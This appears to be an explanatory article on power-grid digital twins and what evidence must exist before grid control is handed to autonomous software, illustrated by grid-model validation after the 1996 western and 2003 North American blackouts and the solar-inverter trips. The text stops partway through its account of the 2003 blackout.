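# Digital twins and autonomous control of power grids: what must be shown before control is handed over

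## How power grids are controlled and what a digital twin is

An electric power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that carries electricity to homes and businesses. In each region, an organisation called the system operator is responsible for keeping the grid balanced and within its limits, and it monitors and adjusts the grid from a control room. A digital twin of a grid is a computer model of that particular network, continually updated with measurements from it. Engineers use the model to predict or guide the network's behaviour. Autonomous control means that software chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one.

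Proposals often combine digital twins with autonomous control. *A Review of Digital Twin Technology* (Till, Black and Liu, 2023) lists, among the uses of a grid twin, producing simulated data to train AI models that would later operate on the physical system. Letting software learn by trial and error on a grid that supplies hospitals would be too dangerous, but its mistakes in a twin do not affect the real grid. The difficulty is deciding how closely the twin must match the grid and what a good result in the twin proves.

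Relays with fixed rules have disconnected faulty lines for generations, with no person involved. Advisory software calculates options and leaves the choice to an operator, the person on shift in the control room. A learned controller differs from relays because training, rather than an engineer's explicit rules, shapes its decisions. It differs from advisory software because the proposal is to let it act alone. A good record for relays or advisory software is therefore little evidence of how learned controllers will perform.

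### Balance, frequency and voltage

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations and batteries must deliver electricity at the moment customers draw it. If a large power station fails, the missing energy comes at first from the spinning mass of the generators still running, which slow down as they give it up. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, so it shows from moment to moment how well the two are balanced across a whole interconnected grid.

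Frequency initially falls at a rate of f × ΔP / (2 × H × S), where f is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the total rating of the spinning machines and H the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply their full output. On a 50-hertz grid with 100,000 megawatts of spinning machines and an H of five seconds, losing 1,000 megawatts makes frequency drop by 0.05 hertz per second. If solar plants, which contribute no spinning mass, replaced half of those machines, the same loss would make frequency drop twice as fast. Solar plants, wind plants and batteries are called inverter-based resources because they connect to the grid through power electronics, and software settings largely determine how they respond.

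Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place and is adjusted mainly through reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the power in an alternating-current system that flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of lines, motors and transformers. It does no net work, but supplying it at a location raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

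Reactive power also uses line capacity. A line that carries 100 megawatts of useful power and 50 units of reactive power has a combined load of about 112, because the two add like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, with the combined load as the longest side. Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances. Heavily loaded lines consume it, so a surplus in one region may do nothing for a shortage two hundred kilometres away. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which can push voltage too high. Very low voltage can keep falling until it collapses, and very high voltage can damage insulation or cause protection to disconnect equipment. A grid model can therefore have the right total generation and still be badly wrong about voltage if it has the reactive power in the wrong places.

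### Who acts, and how fast

Grid behaviour plays out over timescales from microseconds to hours, according to Sauer, an engineer at the University of Illinois. No single controller covers that range, and grids have separate layers of control for different parts of it.

Most of the layers act when a large power station is lost. Protection devices, which automatically disconnect equipment when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, isolate the fault within milliseconds. The spinning mass of the other generators makes up the missing power while frequency falls. Within seconds, each generator's governor, a local speed controller, begins to raise output. According to EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System*, a generating unit usually takes about 30 seconds to reach the extra output and must then hold it for at least 15 minutes. If frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers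 to keep power on for the rest.

Governors stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to normal. Secondary control does that, and PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025) places it in the "minutes" time frame, following the definition of NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. A central computer sends new targets to generators, and the dispatcher in the control room adds manual adjustments. After a large upset, this often takes tens of minutes, according to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012). NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* puts tertiary control next, in which operators rearrange generation so that reserves are ready for another loss. Planning is the level above these controls, and ranges from scheduling the coming hours to deciding years ahead to build a line.

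People already have no part in the fastest layers, because an operator cannot approve an action that must finish in a tenth of a second. The argument over autonomous control is therefore mostly about the slower layers, where operators now decide, and about whether learned software should replace fixed rules in the fast ones. Speed also limits digital twins. Ordinary control-room measurements arrive every few seconds, so a twin that depends on them has data only on the aftermath of a fault.

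### Contingencies, N-1 and cascades

A contingency is the loss of a grid element, such as a line, transformer or generator. The central rule of grid operation, called N-1, is that the grid must survive any single contingency.

Suppose three identical lines bring power to a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts without overheating. The city draws 210 megawatts, so each line carries 70. Then a storm knocks out one line. The power immediately divides among the remaining paths, without anyone rerouting it, in inverse proportion to their impedance (their opposition to alternating current). The two remaining lines now carry 105 megawatts each. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, usually over some minutes. If it sags too close to a tree, current jumps the gap and protection equipment disconnects the line. The last line then carries 210 megawatts, more than twice its limit, and is disconnected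 too. A chain of disconnections in which each one makes the next more likely is called a cascade.

Under N-1, the operator would never have let the three lines carry 210 megawatts. Together they may carry at most 200, so that if any one fails, the other two carry 100 each. Of the 300 megawatts of capacity, 200 is therefore usable and 100 is kept in reserve. The rule applies again after every loss. When two lines are left carrying 100 megawatts each, neither is overloaded, but one more fault would put 200 megawatts on a single line. The operator must cut the transfer to 100 before that happens. North American policy at the time of the 2003 blackout allowed at most 30 minutes for this.

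On a real grid with thousands of lines, control-room software called the energy management system does these calculations. It collects measurements and analyzes long lists of possible failures, called contingencies, every few minutes. The analysis requires data on which lines are in service and relies on state estimation, which calculates the most likely voltages and flows from incomplete and noisy measurements.

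One stale entry can make that software's answer dangerously wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. For example, the real grid may have lost one of its three lines and be carrying 200 megawatts over the other two, while the model still contains all three. The model would then put 67 megawatts on each line and pass the N-1 check, since losing one would leave 100 on each of the others. In reality, one more fault would black out the city.

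### What makes a model a digital twin

Preventing that kind of error is a large part of the case for a digital twin, and it also separates a twin from older models. An offline planning model describes the grid as engineers expect it to be, perhaps with next winter's demand or a line that has not been built yet, and someone has to update it by hand. A training simulator lets operators practise emergencies on a grid that need not be real. For example, the screens in a report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States come from a simulator running an invented network, the Cascadia Synthetic Power System. *Digital Twins for Power Systems* (Thwe, Stefanov and colleagues, 2025) adds the "snapshot twin", which keeps the data from one moment fixed so that engineers can explore what-if questions about it.

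A digital shadow comes closer to a twin. It receives data automatically from the real system but sends nothing back. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, hold that a true twin must be able to control the system it mirrors, and that much of what the industry sells as a twin is only a shadow. Zomerdijk, Palensky and colleagues (2024), in *On Future Power System Digital Twins*, likewise treat two-way automated data exchange as fundamental. Till and colleagues use a broader definition. They distinguish a twin by its online synchronisation with the physical system, and accept that ordinary state estimators and contingency analysis count as twins at a basic level because operators use their output.

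The broader usage suits the question of delegation better because it leaves open who acts on the model's output. Liu and David report a distinction from earlier work by David and Bork between a twin's ability to act and its liberty to do so. A human-supervised twin has the technical means to control the physical system but is not allowed to. A human-actuated twin lacks those means, so it issues work orders for people to carry out. Liu and David say that moving from supervised to fully automated twins requires more trust, but the move also requires grounds for that trust, which are harder to obtain.

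A twin operates in a loop. In the three-line example, the software receives measurements of flows, voltages, and whether each switch is open or closed, and updates the model by removing the line that has tripped. It then predicts that if either remaining line failed, the other would be overloaded. An operator or an automatic controller responds, for example by reducing the output of a distant wind farm and starting a power station inside the city. The software then compares new measurements with its prediction to test the model.

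But each pass through the loop tests the model only under the conditions at that moment. If a twin tracked line flows to within one per cent for a year without a serious fault, that record would give almost no information about its accuracy during a fault. Till and colleagues write that the accuracy a twin needs depends on the phenomenon, and that ordinary flows are the easiest to reproduce, while faults, breaker switching and the disconnection of customers are much harder. Liu and David state more generally that any model is valid only under a limited set of conditions.

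Twins of entire transmission grids were also rare when Till and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023. Most published examples covered a single device, such as a transformer, a solar array or a converter. One larger model, of a network with 40,000 nodes, took in live control-room data but could calculate only settled flows. A 181-node model of the western North American grid could replay historical data but could not run in step with the real network. The most advanced case in the survey was still far from a synchronised copy of a national grid in which software could safely learn to run it. It was a protection system at four substations, which compares measured with estimated values and works out whether a mismatch more likely comes from a fault, a broken instrument or a cyber-attack.

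### Three kinds of simulation model

Building a model of the grid involves choosing which physics to represent. Zomerdijk and colleagues define a power-system twin as a collection of modules and models in one software ecosystem, and these can differ greatly in what they can represent.

The flow of useful power along a line is roughly (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin δ, where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its two ends, X is the line's reactance (the main part of its impedance) and δ is the angle by which the voltage wave at one end leads the wave at the other. A steady-state model, also called a load-flow model, solves equations like this for every line at once to find the state in which the grid settles. An electromechanical model calculates how δ changes over time as generators speed up and slow down. Engineers often call it an RMS model because it represents voltage by its root-mean-square average.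 An electromagnetic-transient model computes the voltage waveform point by point instead of assuming a clean sine wave, as the other two do.

| Model | Typical time step | Events it can represent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state | None: settled conditions only | Overloads and poor voltages after the loss of a line or generator | Whether the grid gets through the seconds in between |
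| Electromechanical | Milliseconds | Frequency dips, power swings between regions, generators falling out of step | Distorted waveforms and the fastest inverter controls |
| Electromagnetic-transient | Microseconds | Faults within a single cycle, inverter switching, surges from lightning or breakers | Little in principle, but the computing cost restricts the area and duration |

Different models of the same grid can predict different outcomes when a short circuit occurs on a line near a large solar plant. A steady-state model may show the line's flow moving elsewhere and every remaining line staying within its limit. An electromechanical model may show the generators swinging against one another for a few seconds and then settling down. An electromagnetic-transient model may show the fault distorting the voltage for a few thousandths of a second, so that the plant's inverters lose track of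 the voltage wave and their protection disconnects the plant. All three calculations can be free of errors, but only the electromagnetic-transient model includes the important event, the plant's disconnection.

For most of the last century this mattered little, because large spinning generators dominated the grid and their inertia slowed its response. Till and colleagues write that electromechanical models were historically sufficient, but that inverter-based resources now require electromagnetic-transient simulation because their electronics switch so fast. That is too strong as a general rule, since a steady-state model is still the right tool for deciding whether the three lines to the city can carry 200 megawatts. But a controller trained only on steady-state flows has not been trained on power swings or inverter trips, even after millions of hours in simulation.

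Control rooms mostly check the conditions the grid settles into after each contingency. *A fortunate decision that you can trust* proposes an energy management system built around a twin that would also check the dynamics and continually re-estimate its own parameters. The design includes a "trust model", a running score of the twin's correctness, safety, security, reliability, credibility and usability. The idea is sensible, since a control room needs to know when its twin has drifted. But the paper presents only a concept, and only operating experience can show whether the score would drop before a bad decision or after it.

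### Five steps of delegation

Control can be handed over to different degrees. Take the moment in the example when one line has failed and the other two carry 105 megawatts each.

- Manual control: the operator notices the overload, works out a remedy and carries it out.
- Advisory: software proposes remedies, such as cutting the distant wind farm by 10 megawatts, and the operator chooses one and acts.
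- Automatic with human veto: software announces the cut and makes it after two minutes unless the operator stops it.
- Bounded autonomy: software makes the cut on its own, but only at named wind farms, only up to a set amount and only while its measurements are sound. Outside those conditions a defined fallback takes over.
- Full autonomy: software may take any action available to it, anywhere on the grid and in any condition, with no preset limits and no person in reserve.

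How far software is trusted to act is separate from how it makes decisions. A remedial action scheme, which takes a preset step such as tripping a generator when it detects defined grid conditions, has bounded autonomy but does no learning. A neural network trained on millions of simulated hours may only give advice.

Other papers divide the range differently. *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung* (2021), a German conference paper, borrows six levels from self-driving cars. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) considers a five-grade scale used in other industries, which runs from manual operation without automatic protection to unattended operation. It places its own assistant closest to the middle grade, "semi-automatic", and insists that operators remain in control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*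 (2025), by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, including staff of the French and Dutch transmission operators RTE and TenneT, uses three modes: human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI-based control. It reports that GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to reach a transmission control room, works only in the assisted mode, and calls for the tool to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries another mode.

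The number of levels of autonomy matters less than the point at which human approval stops being necessary. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) calls this the crucial distinction. With a human "in the loop", nothing happens until a person approves, whereas a human "on the loop" can interrupt a system that is already acting. On a grid, the value of a veto depends on how much time the operator has to use it. An operator with two minutes to consider a cut in a wind farm's output can object, but one with 200 milliseconds cannot, and the system then operates in practice at the next level of autonomy.

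Full autonomy gets little support, even in papers whose terms suggest it. Sharma and Pursiainen's "fully AI-automated" mode is bounded autonomy, because it operates within predefined safety constraints and fallback mechanisms. In the "full AI-based control" of Leyli-abadi and colleagues, a person still directs a set of simple automatic functions, and the system must be able to return to lower levels of automation when something fails.

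Neither framework removes a weakness in falling back to a person. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend automation without a human for stopping cascades, because people are too slow, but they also argue that AI does badly in cascades, because these go beyond the conditions of its training. Both claims are plausible. If both are right, software may hand back control in the middle of a cascade, to an operator who has seconds to understand a situation that he or she did not create. They propose relying on safeguards in the design, including conventional safety functions around the equipment that the AI controls. No trials support this argument from principle, but it does show that a fallback on the fast layers has to be another automatic device, simple enough for engineers to verify by other means.

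### The question in three parts

Whether a twin can justify any of these steps depends on three easily confused questions: whether the model is right, whether the controller works in the model, and whether that result carries over to the grid.

Suppose a controller has learned to manage the three lines by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a high score, in a twin that gives each line a limit of 100 megawatts. To answer the question about the model, engineers compare its output with measurements of the real lines, which is called model validation. To answer the question about the controller, they run it through simulated storms and faults and count the failures. Suppose it handles a million of these without failing, always holding the total at 200 megawatts or less. On a hot, still day, the real lines cool poorly and can carry only 90 megawatts each. The controller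 holds the total at 200, as it learned to do, but one line trips and the other two are overloaded at 100 each. The simulated tests could not have revealed this problem because they all used the 100-megawatt limit.

Even if the limit were corrected, the result might not carry over to the real grid. Human operators tend to stay some way below the limit, so the historical records used to check the model contain few hours near it. A controller scored on how much power it moves will usually operate close to the limit, where there is the least evidence that the model is accurate. Its commands may also arrive late, or a wind farm may fail to respond. Adding a runtime shield, a separate check that blocks an action if a fast simulation predicts a violated limit, is not enough. If the shield takes its limit of 100 megawatts from the same twin, it will let the same mistake through. Engineers call this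 a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, and the only protection against it is evidence from outside the model.

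## The 1996 western blackout and later solar trips: grid models checked against events

The best independent evidence for checking a grid model is a recording of the real grid under stress. Engineers in western North America got one on 10 August 1996, when their grid broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. They replayed the failures in the model that planners used to study the grid's limits, and the simulated grid stayed stable.

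Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) worked out why in *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage*. All three were engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage network in the Pacific Northwest. On the afternoon of the outage, large amounts of power were flowing from Canada and the upper Columbia River to California. Some travelled over alternating-current lines called the California–Oregon Intertie and some over a direct-current line to Los Angeles called the Pacific Intertie. Dams on the lower Columbia, which could have supported voltage partway along the route, were generating little, partly because of programmes to restore fish stocks. Two 500-kilovolt lines were already out of service.

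At 15:42:37 another 500-kilovolt line sagged close to a tree and current jumped the gap. The 1,300 megawatts it had carried moved to other lines. Five minutes later two smaller lines failed, and malfunctioning protection began to disconnect thirteen generators at McNary Dam one after another. Power began surging back and forth between north and south about every four seconds. The swings grew until protection opened the California–Oregon Intertie, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped.

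Small swings of this kind are normal on a long grid and usually die away. The damping ratio, ζ, measures how quickly they do so. Each swing is roughly e^(−2πζ) times the size of the one before, so swings shrink when ζ is positive and grow when it is negative. Shortly before the break-up, the recordings gave a ζ of −7.62 per cent, meaning each swing was about 1.6 times as large as the last. In the discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of the consultancy Powertech Labs reported that the planners' standard model gave 8.1 per cent, or a factor of 0.6. At that rate, the swings would have almost vanished within half a minute.

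### What the 1996 model had wrong

As well as the wrong damping, the simulation showed a frequency dip 60 per cent as large as the recorded one. It also showed steady voltage and constant power on the Pacific Intertie, whereas in the real event the voltage fell and the power swung.

Yet the replay began from the right conditions, because Kosterev and colleagues had set the starting flows from control-room measurements. A digital twin synchronised to those measurements but using the same equations for generators, controls and demand would also have started in the right state and predicted the wrong outcome.

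The planners had assembled their model from data that individual utilities supplied. The BPA engineers changed five parts of it:

- The standard model gave the Pacific Intertie two terminals and simplified controls. The real line had four terminals and a mixture of old mercury-arc and newer thyristor converters. As voltage sank, the older converters lost control of their current at the bottom of each voltage swing and regained it at the top, so the line's power began to swing too. BPA wrote a detailed model that reproduced this.
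- Simulations of this type usually leave out automatic generation control, the computerised part of secondary control. On the day, it replaced McNary's output mainly with power from dams farther up the Columbia, which put more load on lines that were already under strain.
- Large steam plants in the model raised their output as soon as frequency fell. Some real ones take minutes, because their boilers respond slowly. Once the engineers switched off these governors in the simulation, the frequency dip closely matched the recording.
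- Generators on the lower Columbia had voltage controls and limits that the model lacked. Two nearby gas plants were holding a fixed ratio of useful to reactive power instead of supporting voltage, and an operator had cut the reactive output of a third plant, Boardman.
- Even after those changes, the simulated swings died away too easily. The standard model assumed that customers in the Northwest and Canada drew a constant current. It had been a hot Saturday, so the engineers assumed that many air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running and represented part of the demand as motors.

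A plant test could have revealed some of these errors, such as the slow boilers, but it could not have predicted the operator's decision at Boardman. Nobody had measured the mix of appliances customers were using.

With all five changes, the simulation came close to the recording at every stage:

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 hertz, 0% | 0.247 hertz, 0% |
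| After automatic generation control raises output | 0.242 hertz, −2.66% | 0.237 hertz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 hertz, −7.62% | 0.208 hertz, −6.35% |

In the corrected model, the final swings still grew slightly too slowly, each about 1.5 times the last rather than 1.6. But the model now predicted a break-up, and western utilities provisionally adopted the changes to calculate how much power their lines could transfer. Because their usual software still could not represent the Pacific Intertie properly, they also lowered an operating limit by 150 megawatts for the summer of 1997.

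According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the regional coordinating body then required baseline performance tests of power plants across the West, with updates every five years, and used the results to validate its models.

In the printed discussion, John Hauer of PNNL pointed out that a western working group had reported nearly all of the modelling problems, except perhaps the direct-current line, some years before the blackout. The BPA engineers replied that the group's recommendations had been approved but never implemented.

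### How engineers validate a grid model

The work on the 1996 blackout followed a procedure that engineers still use. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes it as a six-step cycle that begins with choosing a suitable disturbance, reconstructing the conditions just before it, and simulating what happened next.

1. Record a disturbance. BPA's control-room readings arrived every two seconds, which gives only two points on a swing that lasts four. Phasor measurement units, the PMUs of the title, measure voltage and current many times a second and stamp each reading with a precise time, so that engineers can line up recordings from distant places.
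2. Reconstruct the grid as it was just before the disturbance, with the right lines in service and the right generation, demand and voltages.
3. Replay the event by applying the same faults and disconnections, at the same times, to the model.
4. Compare the curves. BPA checked the frequency and damping of the swings, the change in the Pacific Intertie's behaviour, the average course of voltage, flow and frequency, and the timing of the swings at different places. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another.
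5. Adjust the model where it disagrees with the recording, preferably only where a plant test or a known setting supports the change. Engineers call this calibration.
6. Run the adjusted model on a different event, without any further adjustment, and compare again.

Only the last step tests whether the model can predict. The 1999 paper compares the corrected model with the same blackout used to correct it. Other recordings existed, including trips of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. Hauer listed these trips, after which the same north–south swing had a damping of 7.5 per cent in 1992 and 4.5 per cent in 1993, and asked whether the improved model reproduced them. The published reply gives no result for such a test. The corrections were well reasoned, but the close agreement in the table is weaker evidence of the model's ability to predict than it looks.

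A validated model does not stay valid. New kinds of generator and demand join the grid, and Allen and Kosterev warn that individually insignificant errors can add up. The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), which promotes the use of PMUs, advises engineers to keep checking and updating their models because power plants and grids change over time. A digital twin that issues commands needs more checks. Till and colleagues would also compare its simulated communications with the real ones, including delays and lost data, and check that its simulated controllers respond as quickly as the real devices.

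### Two explanations of the same blackout

The Powertech engineers had also reproduced the 1996 swings, but in a different way. They found that how demand responds to voltage and how generators control their excitation, the current that sets their voltage, mattered far more than anything else. They changed part of the modeled demand to draw constant power and did not need to represent motors. They thought automatic generation control and the direct-current line affected the swings but did not cause them.

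Kosterev and colleagues objected that a computer program can produce growing swings in several ways. They wrote that Powertech had chosen its demand model without regard to what customers were likely to be running. Powertech had also changed one angle in the controls of the Pacific Intertie from 5 to 9 degrees to approximate the line's behaviour, an adjustment with no physical basis. They warned that a model that fits one set of conditions well may not fit others.

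The warning also applies to their own model, though less strongly, because their mix of motors was an informed guess that they introduced to remove the remaining mismatch.

The two models supported different remedies. In BPA's simulations, capacitors at three places on the network would have prevented the blackout. In Powertech's, adding a capacitor at one of those places, John Day, moved the damping only from −3.2 to −2.7 per cent, so the swings still grew; retuning the stabilisers (controls that counteract swings) at three power plants in southern California stopped them. Software trained in one of these models could therefore have learned to rely on an action that fails in the other, and engineers could not have told from the recording of 10 August which model was right.

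Errors that cancel out in this way are called compensating errors. For example, suppose a grid loses 1,000 megawatts of generation and its frequency settles 0.1 hertz lower. Governors have raised generation and slower motors have drawn less power, together making up the loss with a response of 10,000 megawatts per hertz. Model A, with 8,000 of this from governors and 2,000 from demand, and Model B, with 5,000 from each, both fit the event perfectly.

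On another day half of the governors have no spare capacity, and the grid loses 3,300 megawatts. In Model A, governors supply 4,000 megawatts per hertz of response and demand supplies 2,000, so the predicted drop is 3,300 / 6,000 = 0.55 hertz. In Model B they supply 2,500 and 5,000, so the predicted drop is 0.44 hertz. If relays start to disconnect customers at a drop of 0.5 hertz, only Model A predicts that some customers lose power. More recordings of days like the first would not show which model is right. Engineers would need an event in which the governors and demand behaved differently, or separate tests of each.

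Such events can be decades apart. Apart from a smaller western break-up on 2 July 1996, Kosterev and colleagues knew of no growing or undamped swings on these interties since 1976, which was also the last year the region had so much water for hydroelectric power. Even on 10 August, a test at 10:52 found a healthy damping of 8.4 per cent, but by 15:42 it had fallen to 3.5 per cent.

Demand remains the hardest part of a grid model to get right, because customers change what they switch on and nobody keeps a full inventory of it. According to NASPI's (2013) slides on load modelling, engineers can tune a load model to explain past events accurately, but it can predict future behaviour only in principle and not in detail.

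### Solar plants that switched themselves off

The 1996 model included most of the relevant equipment but represented it incorrectly. Twenty years later, solar plants in California failed in a way that the usual type of model could not represent.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines east of Los Angeles and caused fifteen faults by the end of the day. Protection cleared every one normally. But after the fault at 11:45, which lasted about 42 milliseconds, the grid lost 1,178 megawatts of solar generation, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The plants' own inverters had stopped producing power, even though the fault had not cut any of the plants off from the grid.

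The largest part of the loss, about 700 megawatts, occurred because inverters measured the grid's frequency incorrectly. An inverter tracks the grid's voltage wave with a control called a phase-locked loop and calculates frequency from how fast the wave advances. A fault can shift the wave abruptly, which registers as a change in frequency. If the wave slips back by 11 degrees and the inverter measures over 10 milliseconds, the apparent drop in frequency is 11 / 360 / 0.01, or about 3 hertz. These inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or below, but the true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 hertz.

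About 450 megawatts more was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while voltage is outside a set range. About 100 megawatts tripped on excess direct current for reasons the manufacturers had not yet established. These figures are approximate because they come from control-room readings taken about four seconds apart.

The manufacturers found the false measurement by feeding recorded waveforms from the fault into their inverters. One inverter model then showed a frequency near its trip setting. This was a stronger test than comparing two simulations because it used the actual inverters and waveforms. It also led to a fix, a five-second delay before the inverters trip on low frequency.

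The grid studies that followed were less complete. NERC reports that they left out the false frequency measurement, the main cause of the event, because the software could not represent it and the analysts assumed that new settings would fix it. The analysts concentrated on momentary cessation and deliberately modeled the worst case, in which every solar plant in the area reacted to low voltage in the same way.

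Even there, the result depended on the model. In the extreme case where all those plants tripped, one model of the western grid lost 7,198 megawatts and frequency fell to about 59.37 hertz, low enough for relays to disconnect customers. A second model, which represented generation and demand differently, lost 5,563 megawatts and fell only to 59.623 hertz. Extrapolating from the grid's measured response to past losses gave 59.18 hertz for a loss of about 7,200 megawatts, worse than either simulation. Differences in spare capacity may explain some of that gap, but the gap is in the same direction as the error in 1996, when simulated generators also responded better than real ones.

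The problem then appeared in Texas on 9 May 2021, when a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa. Protection cleared the fault within three cycles, or 50 milliseconds. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) reports a total loss of 1,340 megawatts: 192 at the power station, 36 from wind and 1,112 from solar plants as far as 200 miles away. Some inverters lost synchronism with the grid voltage. Others tripped on voltage spikes shorter than one cycle, or cut their output and recovered slowly because the plant's central controller interfered.

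NERC lists nine causes of solar plant trips in this event and earlier ones. Electromechanical models, the type planners use most, can accurately represent only one of them, a trip on a sudden phase jump. Electromagnetic-transient models can represent eight. They can't represent a trip by the low-frequency relay on a plant's internal lines, because the software has few detailed relay models.

NERC recommends electromagnetic-transient models for every new inverter-based plant, but its own findings show why these models are not enough. ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, already had them for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants but had not validated them. The models appeared to lack the trip thresholds, time limits and fixed logic that had disconnected the real inverters. When ERCOT ran them through standard tests with high voltage and phase jumps, much of the tripping later seen in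 the field did not occur.

NERC distinguishes a model's fidelity, meaning whether it includes the relevant controls and protection, from its quality, meaning whether its settings match the installed equipment. The Texas models fell short on fidelity. Calibration could not have fixed this, because it can correct a trip setting but cannot reveal a trip mechanism missing from the model.

The missing details were often in the manufacturers' own software, and most plant owners did not know their inverters had behaved abnormally until ERCOT asked. ERCOT had tightened its model requirements in 2020 and 2021, but only for newly connecting plants.

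A nearly identical event occurred at the same location on 4 June 2022. NERC's *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance* describes the loss of 2,555 megawatts of generation, including 1,711 megawatts of solar, after protection again cleared a fault normally. The West was still having similar trouble two years later. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, by WECC, which now oversees reliability there, describes four events between March and June 2024. The largest took out 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind, and one also involved batteries.

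### Data centres that left the grid in Virginia

Demand can disappear in the same way. On 10 July 2024 a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, so the area had six brief voltage dips in less than 90 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand then switched to backup power almost simultaneously. This left the grid with too much generation, and frequency and voltage rose.

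These customers' own equipment, not the utility, had disconnected them. Data centres protect their computers with backup power supplies, some of which count voltage dips. After a set number within a minute, typically three, they switch to backup and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. A single dip might have caused little trouble, so a replay of one fault would have missed the problem. To predict the loss, a model would need to include the counter, its settings at each site, and the timing of the attempts to restore the line.

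This kind of error is more serious when many sites share a design. An average can describe a thousand households fairly well if each responds slightly differently to a voltage dip, but sixty large sites with similar equipment and settings may all disconnect at once. The same was true of the solar inverters in California. One wrong assumption about a single product can then make a grid model wrong by more than the output of a large power station.

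### What the rules require

Reliability rules contributed to the solar losses. In 2016 the NERC standard on generator protection, PRC-024, listed 57 hertz in the West beside the words "instantaneous trip". NERC meant that a generator was allowed to disconnect at that frequency, but inverter manufacturers read it as an instruction. In Texas, NERC found that auditors checked documents showing that a plant's voltage and frequency relays had suitable settings, but did not check whether the plant stayed connected in a real fault, and plants with acceptable paperwork kept tripping.

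Three other NERC standards dealt directly with models at the time of the Odessa events. MOD-026 and MOD-027 required owners of large generators to verify their models of voltage control and governors against a staged test or a recorded disturbance, normally every ten years. MOD-033 required planners to compare their model of the whole grid with its actual behaviour at least every two years, including during a disturbance if a suitable one had occurred. Planners set their own limits for unacceptable mismatches. These checks caught wrong governor data of the kind that mattered in 1996. But a staged test disturbs a plant only slightly while it stays connected, so it does not show what would make the plant trip.

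In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC in the United States, issued Order 901, directing NERC to write standards for inverter-based resources. The standards were to cover sharing data, validating models, studying the grid and staying connected through faults. FERC set deadlines in November of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and called for all of the standards to be enforceable by 2030. One of the resulting standards, PRC-029, which FERC approved in July 2025, requires the resources to stay connected, rather than just requiring certain relay settings. NERC also drafted MOD-026-2 to replace MOD-026 and MOD-027 and extend verification to electromagnetic-transient models.

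NERC has used alerts to act faster than it can through standards. It issued two about solar plants in 2017 and 2018, after the California events and before the Texas losses. In May 2025 it issued an alert at its highest level, "essential actions", on the performance and modelling of inverter-based resources. A September 2025 alert recommended ways to model, study and connect large loads such as data centres. Companies that receive these alerts must report back to NERC, but alerts do not have the force of standards. When NERC issued the alert on large loads, no NERC standard required a data centre to stay connected through a fault.

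## The 2003 North American blackout: a control room without a working live model

In 1996 the western planners' model predicted the wrong outcome from the right flows because it misrepresented the equipment. A live model can also fail when its equations are sound but its information about which lines are in service is false. On 14 August 2003 the live model at the organisation overseeing the grid in northern Ohio was out of use for most of the afternoon, and the utility running that grid did not know that its alarms had stopped working.

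The blackout that followed hit eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days.

### The afternoon of 14 August

FirstEnergy, the utility, ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. MISO, the Midwest's regional coordinator, was supposed to watch for dangers across FirstEnergy's area and many others. At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a result that disagreed with the measurements by more than the permitted margin. A line belonging to another utility had gone out of service, but nobody had yet linked its status to the estimator, so the model still treated it as in service. An analyst corrected the entry and had a good result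 by 13:00. While looking for the error, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

MISO noticed at about 14:40, but by then the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and tripped. Its status was not linked to the estimator either, and the calculation failed again. An operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service, so he kept trying to solve a model that included it until about 15:29. A call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, established that the line was out of service. The loss of Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on northern Ohio, and it contributed to the blackout only by disabling MISO's model.

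MISO's last successful contingency analysis before these events dated from 13:07. At 13:31, a 597-megawatt generating unit at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shut down. Any software relying on the 13:07 result would have treated that unit as still running.

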